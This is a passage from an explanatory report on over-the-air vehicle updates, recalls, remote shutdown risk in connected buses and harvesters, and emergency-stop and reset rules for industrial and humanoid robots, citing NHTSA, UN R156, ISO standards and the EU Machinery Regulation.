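NHTSA closed its original investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental steering override of the kind that the single-pull option addresses. But owners of existing cars had to find that option in a menu and turn it on, and NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

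The testers found another weakness when they covered the camera that watches the driver. They could not identify any difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. This is a serious gap for drivers who block the camera, but the test does not show how the update works when the camera has a clear view of the driver's face.

NHTSA also asked about changes Tesla made after the recall. Tesla had adjusted the sensitivity of the new monitoring, so the remedy the agency was judging had already changed. Tesla had separately released updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and high-speed crashes in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall, and it wanted to know why the recall did not include these updates. A safety fix outside a recall may help just as much, but it lacks the public record that a recall creates.

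As with Waymo's school bus incidents, a count of crashes after the update does not show whether the update made crashes rarer. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the update. Because owners installed it at different times, investigators could compare updated and non-updated cars driven in the same weeks. Owners who update promptly may be more careful drivers, so the comparison would need to adjust for that.

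No answer to the query has been published. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* still listed it as open in April 2026, and no closure had been reported by early December, more than two and a half years after it began.

NHTSA has closed other Tesla investigations after remote updates. In April 2026, it ended an investigation of about 2.59 million vehicles over a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the known incidents mostly caused minor damage and that Tesla had improved how the cars detect obstacles and blocked cameras. The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. According to The EV Report, NHTSA also closed an investigation into loss of power steering, following a recall and a drop in complaints after a software update.

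Drivers notice when the steering becomes heavy or the car hits a garage door, so complaints are a fairly good measure of whether those repairs worked. They can also reveal a failed repair. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query after five owners of Ford Maverick pickups reported that their rear-view cameras still froze after a software remedy. Autopilot's problem is harder to measure through complaints, since an inattentive driver is unlikely to complain about too few warnings.

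### Jeeps that lost power on the road

On 10 October 2025, Stellantis, which owns Jeep, sent an over-the-air update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Electrek reports that some owners had to have their cars towed and others suddenly lost power while driving. Several dealers did not know about the update.

According to The EV Report, the update could disrupt communication between the module that connects the car to outside networks and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset while the car was moving. The company opened an investigation on 14 October, and NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025) dates the recall report 17 October. The recall covered 24,238 cars, and nobody had reported a crash or injury.

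A health check in the driveway could easily have missed this fault, because a car could start normally and lose power later. Stellantis believed that all the recalled cars had the fault, so any staging it used did not confine the problem to a small first group. A safer design would keep the old version for several days, record unexpected resets during driving and, if any occurred, restore the old version the next time the car was parked.

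Stellantis could still reach the cars remotely, and WardsAuto reports that the company quickly applied a temporary fix through the cars' backend systems while it developed a permanent one. The permanent repair took longer. A copy of NHTSA's recall data, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), still described the remedy as under development in May 2026, although such copies can be out of date.

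The driver of a Wrangler that loses power can look for a gap in the traffic and coast to the shoulder. A driverless car would have to do this itself. An update that disabled its computers, brakes or steering along with the motor would leave it with no way to reach a minimal risk condition.

### When the computer cannot start

In November 2023, the American electric vehicle maker Rivian began sending out software version 2023.42. Some cars' infotainment screens stopped working during the installation. Wassym Bensaid, who led the company's software team, explained on Reddit that Rivian had sent out the wrong build, with the wrong security certificates, because of a "fat finger" mistake. Rivian cancelled the release. Most of the affected cars could still drive, but Bensaid warned that some might need a physical repair.

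Rivian released a different version from the one testers had approved, so more thorough testing would not have prevented the failure. An automatic comparison of the two files before release would have caught the mistake. Checking the certificates before replacing the old software, or restoring that software when the installation failed, could also have protected the cars. Rivian had separated the screens from the driving controls, which limited the harm, but drivers lost information they normally rely on.

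The security company CrowdStrike had a much larger failure on 19 July 2024. It sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its protection software. The software read the file early in startup and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike had a correction ready, but the affected computers kept crashing before they could download it. Some got it after repeated restarts, when the download finished before the crash. For many others, a technician had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand, often after finding the key to an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike had been sending this type of file to its customers without a staged release, and introduced staged releases afterwards.

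A car has the same weakness if the program that receives updates depends on software that an update can break. The bootloader and the old version need their own protected memory, and ideally so does a basic program for contacting the manufacturer. Without these protections, a bad update can leave a car that can't be repaired remotely. If that happened to 1% of two million cars, technicians would have to visit or tow 20,000 of them. A robotaxi company can install updates at its depots, where staff are nearby, but a privately owned driverless car could fail in an airport car park or outside a remote cottage.

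### Cars that never get the update

Tesla's recall shows how long a software update takes to reach the last privately owned cars. The table uses counts from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), which cover 2,031,220 recalled vehicles.

| Tesla's report filed | Cars counted as remedied | Share | Cars remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| July 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
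| October 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| January 2025 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| January 2026 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Reaching almost 99% of the cars is very good for a recall of this size, but progress had slowed to fewer than 2,000 cars in the last quarter. At that rate, updating the rest would take more than three years. By contrast, Waymo's school bus update reached all of its affected cars in 13 days.

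Some of the remaining Teslas may no longer be on the road. The recall includes cars from as early as 2012, yet Tesla reported none of the two million as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe. Others may sit in garages without a signal, or their owners may keep postponing the installation. A second Tesla recall, over software that might not detect an unlatched hood, is similarly incomplete. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows about 13,000 of 1.85 million cars without the remedy in July 2026.

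Owners have understandable reasons to wait. An update may take the car out of use for an hour, remove a feature they like or introduce a new fault. Jeep owners who postponed the October 2025 update were better off for it. But other road users also bear the risk of an unrepaired driving system.

For a serious fault, the manufacturer could prevent the automated driving system from starting until the car has the update. This would protect other people while still letting the owner drive by hand, if the car has a steering wheel. An offline car cannot receive an order to switch the system off, so the method would need either a connection or a stored expiry date. It would also give the manufacturer lasting control over somebody else's property, which raises a security question when the company is in another country.

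Cars can also outlast the company or network that supports them. The electric carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. NHTSA had opened three investigations into its Ocean model between February and May that year, according to RecallCheck, over unintended movement, doors that failed to open and unexpected braking. When a manufacturer closes, owners may lose the engineers who understand the software, the servers that deliver updates and access to the signing key. Someone would have to take over all three for a driverless car or retire its driving system.

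### What UN Regulation No. 156 covers

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, sets rules for software updates in the countries that apply it. The European Union has required compliance for all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not apply the regulation. A manufacturer must obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. It must record which software belongs in each type of vehicle, identify which cars an update suits, and assess whether the update affects safety or anything the authorities have approved. If an update changes an approved function, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it.

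The regulation also requires the manufacturer to protect the update from tampering. Before an over-the-air installation starts, the car must have enough power to finish it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The owner must be told what the update is for and whether it succeeded. If driving during the installation would be dangerous, the car must prevent it.

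These requirements directly address what happened at Rivian. They would be less certain to prevent a fault like Jeep's, which can appear on the road after a successful installation. For Autopilot, they could establish which cars had the new warnings, but finding out whether the warnings kept drivers' attention would require a study of drivers.

The same limit applies to learned software. The regulation requires reasonable processes for testing software, but it sets no maximum failure rate for recognising a school bus or a person in fog. An inspector can confirm that a car received exactly the parameters the manufacturer intended without knowing how the car will respond to a scene that nobody tested.

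In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a deeper investigation into whether Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), detects when glare, dust or fog has reduced visibility and warns the driver in time. The agency will also assess Tesla's updates to that function. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine known crashes, one of them fatal. Land Line reports that failures occurred both before and after software updates, and that in several cases the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has acknowledged that limits in its data may have led to underreporting.

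According to Newsday, Tesla told regulators that three of the nine crashes would not have occurred, presumably if the cars had been running newer software. By that estimate, the update would not have prevented the other six. Investigators could replay all nine crashes through both versions of the software, then drive updated cars in glare and fog that the engineers had not used for training. The results would matter even more for a driverless car, which could not hand control to a person when its cameras could no longer detect the road.

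## Buses whose manufacturer could disable them remotely

A manufacturer that can send new software to a vehicle can often disable it through the same connection. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county, checked its electric buses for such a connection and found one in a bus built by the Chinese company Yutong. The buses have human drivers and no automated driving system, so the case concerns who can disable a vehicle remotely rather than how well software drives.

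### The test in the mine

Ruter tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL in a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside radio signals. A Newsday photograph shows a Yutong bus under test there on 14 August 2025. Ruter let the newspaper Aftenposten follow the test and released the results on 28 October, according to Nahverkehrs-praxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*.

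Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus had a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card, which gave the manufacturer direct access for software updates and diagnostics. The connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply, and Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The buses' cameras had no internet connection, so nobody could use them to watch passengers remotely.

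The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, which made it safer from remote interference. But the test was a poor comparison of Chinese and European manufacturers, because it covered one bus of each make and the European one was three years older. Jeppe Gaard, chief operating officer of the Danish transport authority Movia, told NBC News that any electric bus or car with online access to its software can in principle be deactivated remotely (Thubron, *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*).

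### A capability without evidence of misuse

Ruter showed that the connection existed and which systems it reached, and inferred from this that Yutong could stop a bus. Ruter reported no actual shutdown, as EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) points out, and no sign that Yutong had ever attempted one. Some accounts went well beyond what Ruter said, including a social media post, reproduced by Thubron, which claimed that Yutong could "remotely detonate its buses".

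Ruter also found that the bus's systems were barely integrated. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) takes this as a sign that nobody had tried to hide a way to shut the bus down. That is plausible but not very reassuring, since an openly acknowledged maintenance link could be used to shut it down just as well.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends over-the-air updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions without affecting vehicle control. This is hard to reconcile with a connection that reaches the battery and power controls. Perhaps Yutong was describing the updates it sends, and Ruter was describing what the connection would allow. If so, a company policy protects the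 buses, and Yutong could change it.

A joint test could settle much of the disagreement. Yutong's engineers would use all the access they have to try to disable a bus in the mine without Ruter's approval. If they failed, the claim that this is "technically impossible" would be far more credible. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers simulated a manufacturer's remote access to a pickup they owned to demonstrate how someone could abuse it.

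### What other authorities found

Movia, which runs bus services in and around Copenhagen, needs 613 electric buses on a normal weekday, and Yutong built 262 of them, according to Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025). A command that disabled every Yutong bus would take 43% of those electric buses out of service. Movia's table lists 420 buses from Chinese companies, while news reports usually say it has 469 Chinese-made buses. The difference matches the 49 from Ebusco, a Dutch company that has its buses assembled in China with mostly Chinese components. A rule based on the manufacturer's nationality would miss the Ebusco buses.

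The Danish civil protection agency, SAMSIK, told Movia in September 2025 that it knew of no case where anyone had remotely deactivated an electric bus. It advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component shared by many buses could allow an attack on the whole fleet, regardless of who made the buses.

Movia then hired the auditing firm EY. EY's assessment, published in September 2026, found real but manageable risks and no grounds for treating Chinese buses as generally less secure, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, EconoTimes reports. Yutong's perfect score for documented software update procedures therefore shows that its documentation is good, but cannot overturn a technical finding such as Ruter's.

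In Britain, a former transport secretary, Lord Harper, told the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 that he understood officials had confirmed a flaw that allowed remote interference. The minister, Lord Hendy, replied that departments were still looking into it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In May the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the risk was under control. *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (Beyond the Vote, 2026) summarises her reasons: England has about 600 Yutong buses, 2% of all its buses, and technicians update them in workshops instead of remotely. Yutong's share of England's 5,000 electric buses is higher, at about 12%.

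Canberra gave a similar answer in the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Answer to question on notice* (2025), which states that over-the-air updates had never been enabled on its Yutong buses and that its own transport agency installs new software. Singapore first relied on manufacturers' assurances that its existing buses could not be controlled remotely, then began additional checks, according to its Ministry of Transport's *Independent Testing to Verify Cybersecurity Capabilities of Electric Public Bus Manufacturer* (2026).

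Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, judged in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) that Chinese actors were unlikely to launch a cyberattack on their own country's vehicle brands. An attack would presumably ruin Yutong's exports, which earned it more than its domestic sales in 2025. But the ministry expects the risk to grow if relations worsen, which is also when Norway might need buses to evacuate civilians or move troops. A supplier could also slowly disable a fleet without hacking, by withholding parts and service.

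The ministry expects that by 2033, without new measures, about 60% of Norwegian buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. It has proposed guidance under which counties would buy a substantial share of their buses from other countries and use several manufacturers. Counties could also depart from the zero-emission requirement where necessary for security. The proposal contains no ban, and the consultation on it closed on 19 November 2026.

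### Stolen harvesters that would not start

In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. They moved some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's account came from an unnamed local contact, who thought the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

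Many people welcomed this use of a remote lock, which is technically very close to what Ruter feared. The lock works the same way whether the person in the cab is a thief or a farmer. A government could order a manufacturer to lock harvesters during a trade dispute, or an intruder could lock them at harvest time for ransom.

Letting whoever holds a machine refuse remote commands would be an obvious protection, but it would also have let the troops in Melitopol refuse the lock. The right to approve a command would have to stay with the registered owner, who would need a secure way to prove ownership after losing the machine.

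Remote locking can also be designed to do less harm. General Motors' OnStar service can stop a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idle speed without disabling its brakes or steering, according to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*. A command that abruptly cut a moving bus's power would put its driver in the same position as the Jeep owners whose update failed on the road.

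### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The United States has restricted who may supply the software that connects cars to outside networks or drives them without a human. The Commerce Department adopted its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025, and it took effect on 17 March. Starting with model year 2027, the rule bans the import and sale of cars containing either kind of software if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. A ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year.

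The software ban therefore already applies to new cars and bars driving systems such as Baidu's. Congress may go further. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced a Connected Vehicle Security Act on 22 July 2026, according to energysecurityfreedom's *Your EV and Even Your Combustion Car Can Be Shut Off Remotely*.

The rule does not apply to vehicles above 10,000 pounds, so it would not cover a Yutong city bus. The department said it would deal with trucks and buses separately. The rule also exempts software completed before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese or Russian supplier maintains or alters it after that date. This condition keeps the original supplier from adding harmful code later, but it also prevents the engineers who know the software best from repairing it, so a carmaker that keeps the software needs other people who can.

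Excluding a supplier prevents that company from disabling vehicles remotely, but other manufacturers keep the same ability. An American carmaker can still disable its customers' cars, as can anyone who breaks into its systems. Intruders may also find it easier to attack a supplier than each vehicle separately. Ruter reported that experts had found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong, though the provider has since fixed them.

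### Protections and the time they cost

Ruter can protect its present buses fairly easily because only one route leads from the outside to their critical functions. It is installing a barrier on that route so it can delay incoming signals and examine updates before they reach the bus. It is also developing firewalls and tightening its requirements for new buses. Today's buses have roughly the functions of a 2016 car, but Ruter expects later models to be harder to protect because their systems will be more closely connected.

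Local approval of updates works only if the people approving them can recognise a harmful one. Ruter could try each update on one bus for a week, which would reveal a fault that appears immediately but not a command set to take effect a year later. The Norwegian ministry acknowledges that vulnerabilities in vehicle software are hard to find. The trial would also delay urgent security fixes by a week, leaving the rest of the fleet exposed to a weakness that attackers may already know about.

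Workshop updates are slower still. Yutong's British dealer requires the operator's written permission and an in-person visit for every update, according to routeone. If an update took an hour per bus, ten technicians would need 30 hours each to cover the roughly 300 Yutong buses that Ruter runs. That is manageable for buses that return to a depot every night. The visits prevent a manufacturer from changing the whole fleet at once, but the technicians still install the manufacturer's file. If the mobile connection stays open for diagnostics, someone must also check that it cannot carry commands.

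Removing the SIM card disconnects a bus immediately, as Bus-News explains, and EY recommended having this option. But the operator also loses other connected services. A shutdown command could reach hundreds of buses in seconds, before staff could remove the cards. Operators would therefore have to remove them as soon as they had reason to worry, perhaps during a diplomatic crisis.

Separate networks avoid the need for such a decision. A bus could send out battery readings while its wiring blocked any outside message from reaching the battery controls. The manufacturer could still diagnose a fault remotely, but a technician would have to repair it in person.

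Another protection is to require both the manufacturer and the operator to sign each command, so that a government with power over the manufacturer could not disable the fleet by itself. If each signatory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 1 in a million. The risks would not be independent if both signatories kept their keys with the same cloud provider. Requiring a second signature also causes delay. If each signatory misses 5% of urgent night-time calls, nearly 10% of those calls will lack a required signature.

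Any vehicle that can be cut off from its manufacturer must be able to run offline. This is simple for a bus, because the driver can keep driving without the link and stop the bus if something goes wrong. A city therefore gives up little safety by refusing all remote commands. A robotaxi company can't refuse them, because its cars need the link for emergency geofencing orders and remote assistance, and most companies' cars stop when they lose it. A city that no longer trusted the manufacturer of its driverless taxis could cut them off only by taking them out of service.

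For driverless fleets, a more workable protection is to limit how quickly one person can stop cars. One employee might be allowed to stop ten cars a minute and need a second person's authorisation to go faster. At that rate, an intruder with one stolen password would need about seven and a half hours to stop all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, which would give the company time to notice and revoke the password. The same limit would slow the company if it discovered a dangerous fault at night and could not reach the second person.

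## Emergency stop and reset on factory robots

Anyone near a factory robot may stop it, and only restarting it is restricted, whereas bus operators want to keep outsiders from stopping their vehicles. Machine builders adopted this rule long before robots ran learned software. It suits embedded AI well because an emergency stop works even when the software has failed. But the rule conflicts with remote reset, and it assumes that a machine is safe once its power is off, which is not true of a robot that has to balance on two legs.

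### What happens when someone presses the button

In normal operation, a program works out where a robot arm should go next and sends commands to the drives, which feed current to the motor in each joint. The emergency stop bypasses that program. Pressing the button typically opens two contacts on separate circuits. A safety relay or small safety controller monitors both circuits and cuts power to the motors as soon as either opens, so the arm still stops if one contact has welded shut. The brakes need electricity to stay open, so springs then clamp them shut.

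An emergency stop cuts power to the robot's motors, so they can't drive the arm, whether the program has crashed or is still sending commands to swing it into somebody. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains why it is valuable to keep the stop circuit separate from the AI. Engineers traditionally argue that a system is safe by showing that its behaviour is deterministic and harmless. The methods used to build AI differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that engineers need other arguments for it, but they don't need those arguments for a stop circuit that contains no AI.

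The main international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function without impairing protections such as the release of trapped people. The machine must also be designed so that the person pressing the button does not have to consider the consequences. For example, a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a gripper should not have to wonder whether the stop will drop an engine block on someone else.

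The designer therefore has to consider the consequences of an emergency stop beforehand. A gripper that holds a car door by suction may need to keep its vacuum pump running after the arm has stopped. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), forbids control systems that let a held piece fall.

Designers also have to decide how much equipment each button stops. ISO's default is for a button to stop the whole machine, but it allows buttons that stop smaller sections where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The sections must be clearly marked. Marking them is simple for a fenced robot but harder for 50 mobile robots in one hall, where a worker may not know whether the nearest button stops the robot coming round the corner.

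Under both the standard and the Regulation, an emergency stop is a backup to fences and sensors.

### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once; the machine coasts or its brakes clamp | Off | Yes |
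| 1 | The drives slow the machine under power | Off once it has stopped | Yes |
| 2 | The drives slow the machine under power | Still on | No |

Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, describes a category 0 stop as uncontrolled. This works well for a slow arm with strong brakes, but a heavy turntable without brakes may keep spinning for a long time. A category 1 stop lets the motors slow the turntable before the power is cut, which can be quicker and gentler. This stop depends on the drives for a moment longer, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed interval even if the turntable is still moving. ISO leaves the choice of category to a risk assessment.

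In ordinary work, a category 2 stop lets a robot hold its position while a worker loads a part and then continue without restarting. But its motors still have power, so a fault or a stray command could move it. The European Union allows such a stop for operational reasons if the machine monitors and maintains its standstill. In an emergency, neither that monitoring nor the robot's own software can substitute for removing the power.

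### Why a reset must not restart the robot

An emergency stop button stays engaged until someone releases it, usually by twisting or pulling it. This manual reset must not start the machine and only allows a separate start command. The operating instructions must also call for an inspection of the machine before the reset, according to a summary of the ISO standard by iTeh Standards, an authorised distributor.

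The two steps protect people who have gone inside to find out what went wrong. In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, entered a robot station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault after the conveyor stopped. According to the US Department of Labor, the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her.

Sensors at the edge of a robot's area cannot always provide this protection. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, detects a person walking through it, but the beams are clear again once the person is inside. A robot that restarted whenever its curtain was clear could hit that person. The reset button therefore belongs outside the area, where the person pressing it can see the whole danger zone and nobody inside can reach it.

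European Union law requires the manufacturer to ensure either that the operator can make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts and leave people time to get out or prevent the start.

Remote reset makes it hard to confirm that nobody is near the robot. An engineer in another city may know exactly why the robot stopped, but cannot hear a shout and may not be able to see a technician kneeling behind the conveyor. A camera helps, but it has blind spots, its picture can freeze, and someone may enter the area after the engineer has looked.

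There is still a reasonable case for remote reset. A warehouse may have nobody on site at 3 a.m., and having a technician drive an hour to clear a false alarm wastes money and delays deliveries. If sensors cover the danger zone's entire floor and block a start whenever anyone is inside, a remote operator could meet the European requirement more reliably than a tired worker glancing through a fence. But the sensors would have to detect someone lying still on top of a machine as well as someone walking past it. If the detection relied on machine learning, it would itself become a safety function and need approval as one.

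Most factories would be safer if they divided the job between a remote engineer and a person at the fence. The engineer can restart the robot's computer, inspect its records and install a correction while the motors have no power. The person at the fence then checks the area and performs the safety reset. People who need to work inside can put their own padlocks on the power isolator, so that no command can restart the robot until they have all removed their locks. This keeps most of the benefit of remote repair, but it doesn't help a warehouse with nobody on site.

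### What a network delay costs in distance

Engineers use a simple formula to decide how far a protective device must be from a dangerous machine:

S = K × T + C

*S* is the minimum distance, *K* is a person's approach speed, and *T* is the total time from detecting the person to the end of the dangerous movement. *C* is an allowance for how far the person can reach towards the danger before the device detects them.

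For someone walking, *K* is 1,600 mm per second. If a robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person covers 800 mm in that time, so the device must be at least 800 mm plus *C* away. For a pressure-sensitive floor mat, *C* is commonly 1,200 mm, so the mat must be at least 2 metres away.

If the stop signal has to cross a network that adds 0.2 seconds, *T* rises to 0.7 seconds and the distance increases by 320 mm, to 1,120 mm plus *C*. With the same mat, the total is 2.32 metres. For a robot that can reach 2 metres in every direction, the radius of the protected area grows from 4 to 4.32 metres, which takes up about 8 more square metres of factory floor.

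The formula with *C* comes from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. The current 2024 edition splits the allowance into a reach distance, *D*<sub>DS</sub>, and a supplement, *Z*, for other factors that affect the separation. The delay still contributes *K* × *T*, so the extra 320 mm stays the same.

Engineers have to use the longest delay the system permits when calculating the safe distance, since using the average could leave a person too close to the robot. Safety networks limit the delay by sending regular messages and stopping the machine if one arrives too late. A limit of 0.2 seconds adds 320 mm to the required distance, even if most messages arrive in 0.02 seconds. A shorter limit saves space but causes more unnecessary stops. At ten messages a second, or 864,000 a day, the robot stops about nine times a day if just one message in 100,000 arrives too late. Workers who have to walk over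 and reset it that often may look for a way to disable the check.

These figures apply to devices that react automatically. If a bystander needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press a button, the person at risk can walk another 2,400 mm. If a remote observer does this instead, a 0.2-second video delay and a 0.2-second command delay add another 640 mm. A remote stop is still useful for a robot that is damaging goods or straying from its route, but it cannot replace a sensor beside the machine.

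### The 2025 robot standard

ISO revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025 for the first time since 2011. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including the gripper, workpiece and fencing. The revision makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds cybersecurity, and incorporates guidance on robots working close to people that ISO had published separately.

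The revised standard refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. The distinction matters because an arm that can bump into a worker without injuring them can injure them if it is holding a knife.

Some robots work without a fence by monitoring their distance from each person and slowing down or stopping as someone gets closer. The safe distance then has to account for the robot's movement as well as the worker's. If a robot is approaching a worker at 1,000 mm per second, a 0.2-second delay before braking adds 200 mm for the robot's movement and 320 mm for the worker's. A network delay that is tolerable for a fenced robot can therefore make work alongside people impractically slow.

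The 2011 edition already protected a worker controlling a robot with a hand-held pendant, for instance to teach it a new movement, by preventing any other source from starting the robot or taking control. Remote support from a manufacturer needs the same protection. The technician beside the arm should be able to lock out the remote engineer, who should not be able to undo the lock.

### European rules from January 2027

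The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A law simplifying the EU's AI rules amended it in July 2026, but *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, still gave that date in August. The Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and an official paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the date there. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Gowling WLG, states that there is no transition period.

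Without the July amendment, manufacturers would have had to follow the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI alongside the Machinery Regulation. Now the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Regulation will apply without them for up to 18 months, although its own provisions on software and learning machines will already be in force. EUROGIP notes that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the Commission writes.

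In January 2026, the European machine tool association CECIMO published its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, which asked for the cybersecurity provisions to be postponed because the relevant standards were not due until late that year. Several industry associations also sought to delay the independent assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after official guidance on the subject was complete. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both requests. The manufacturers' complaint about missing standards is fair, but workers would have borne the risk of the delay. That autumn, *Webinar*, an event announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE, still listed the cybersecurity and AI requirements among those arriving with the Regulation the following January.

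#### Machines that change their own behaviour

Under the Regulation, control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy must not cause a machine to act outside its defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

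Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A log must record interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. The log would help investigators establish which version a robot was running. Uncertainty about software versions has repeatedly made it difficult to judge Waymo's repairs.

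A limited movement space is the easiest of these conditions to enforce for learned software, because a separate safety controller can stop an arm that crosses a boundary regardless of why the AI moved it there. The duty to make correction possible is harder to interpret. Manufacturers can comply if it means that someone can halt the robot, restrict it or restore an earlier version, but few could promise compliance if it means that engineers can remove a particular bad behaviour from a trained model on demand.

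The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A robot that adjusts its own parameters while it works would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that the manufacturer trains beforehand, freezes and replaces every few months. This matters because the European Parliament's summary lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning among the products that need third-party assessment. Gowling WLG takes the broader view that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need such assessment.

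#### Supervising a mobile robot from elsewhere

The European Union allows a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift, only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The system may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

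"Indirectly" presumably includes cameras, so the Regulation allows a remote restart. But the supervisor needs a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and surroundings, and the machine must perform its safety functions by itself even while following remote orders. A supervisor therefore cannot send a forklift into a person its sensors have detected. Waymo's agent in Michigan, who wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals, had more influence over safety than these rules would allow. But the Regulation does not cover ordinary motor vehicles, which have their own approval rules.

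Read literally, the visibility condition also applies to the stop command. That would be perverse, since a supervisor who can no longer see the forklift has a very good reason to stop it. Designers can avoid the problem by making the machine stop automatically when it loses the supervisory link. The Regulation also requires that a broken network connection not create a hazard or prevent a stop that someone has already ordered. A warehouse forklift can usually meet these requirements by braking where it is, but a car that stops on an expressway may not be safe.

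### Humanoid robots that need power to stand

Cutting power to a bolted-down robot arm makes it safer, provided that its brakes hold. A two-legged humanoid robot balances by making constant small movements, so if an emergency stop cuts power to its motors, it may fall on the person who pressed the button or someone else nearby.

As a rough estimate, if a robot 1.7 metres tall fell like a rigid, uniform rod without its feet sliding, its top would hit the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the height. This is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and hit the floor more slowly, but it could also be carrying something heavy.

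In the distance calculation, *T* also has to include the robot's fall, because the dangerous movement ends only when the robot is on the floor. If the fall takes 1.5 seconds, a person walks 2.4 metres in that time, and the allowance for a floor mat brings the distance to 3.6 metres. That distance starts at the edge of the area the robot could fall into, which is 1.7 metres from its feet, so the boundary would have to be 5.3 metres away. Few production lines have that much empty floor around each worker's station.

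Each stop category has a drawback for such a robot. Category 0 makes it fall. Category 2 keeps it standing with its motors powered, which is not permitted as an emergency stop. Category 1 looks the most promising because the robot could kneel or sit down before its power goes off. Agility Robotics, an American company, announced a category 1 stop for its two-legged robot Digit in March 2025.

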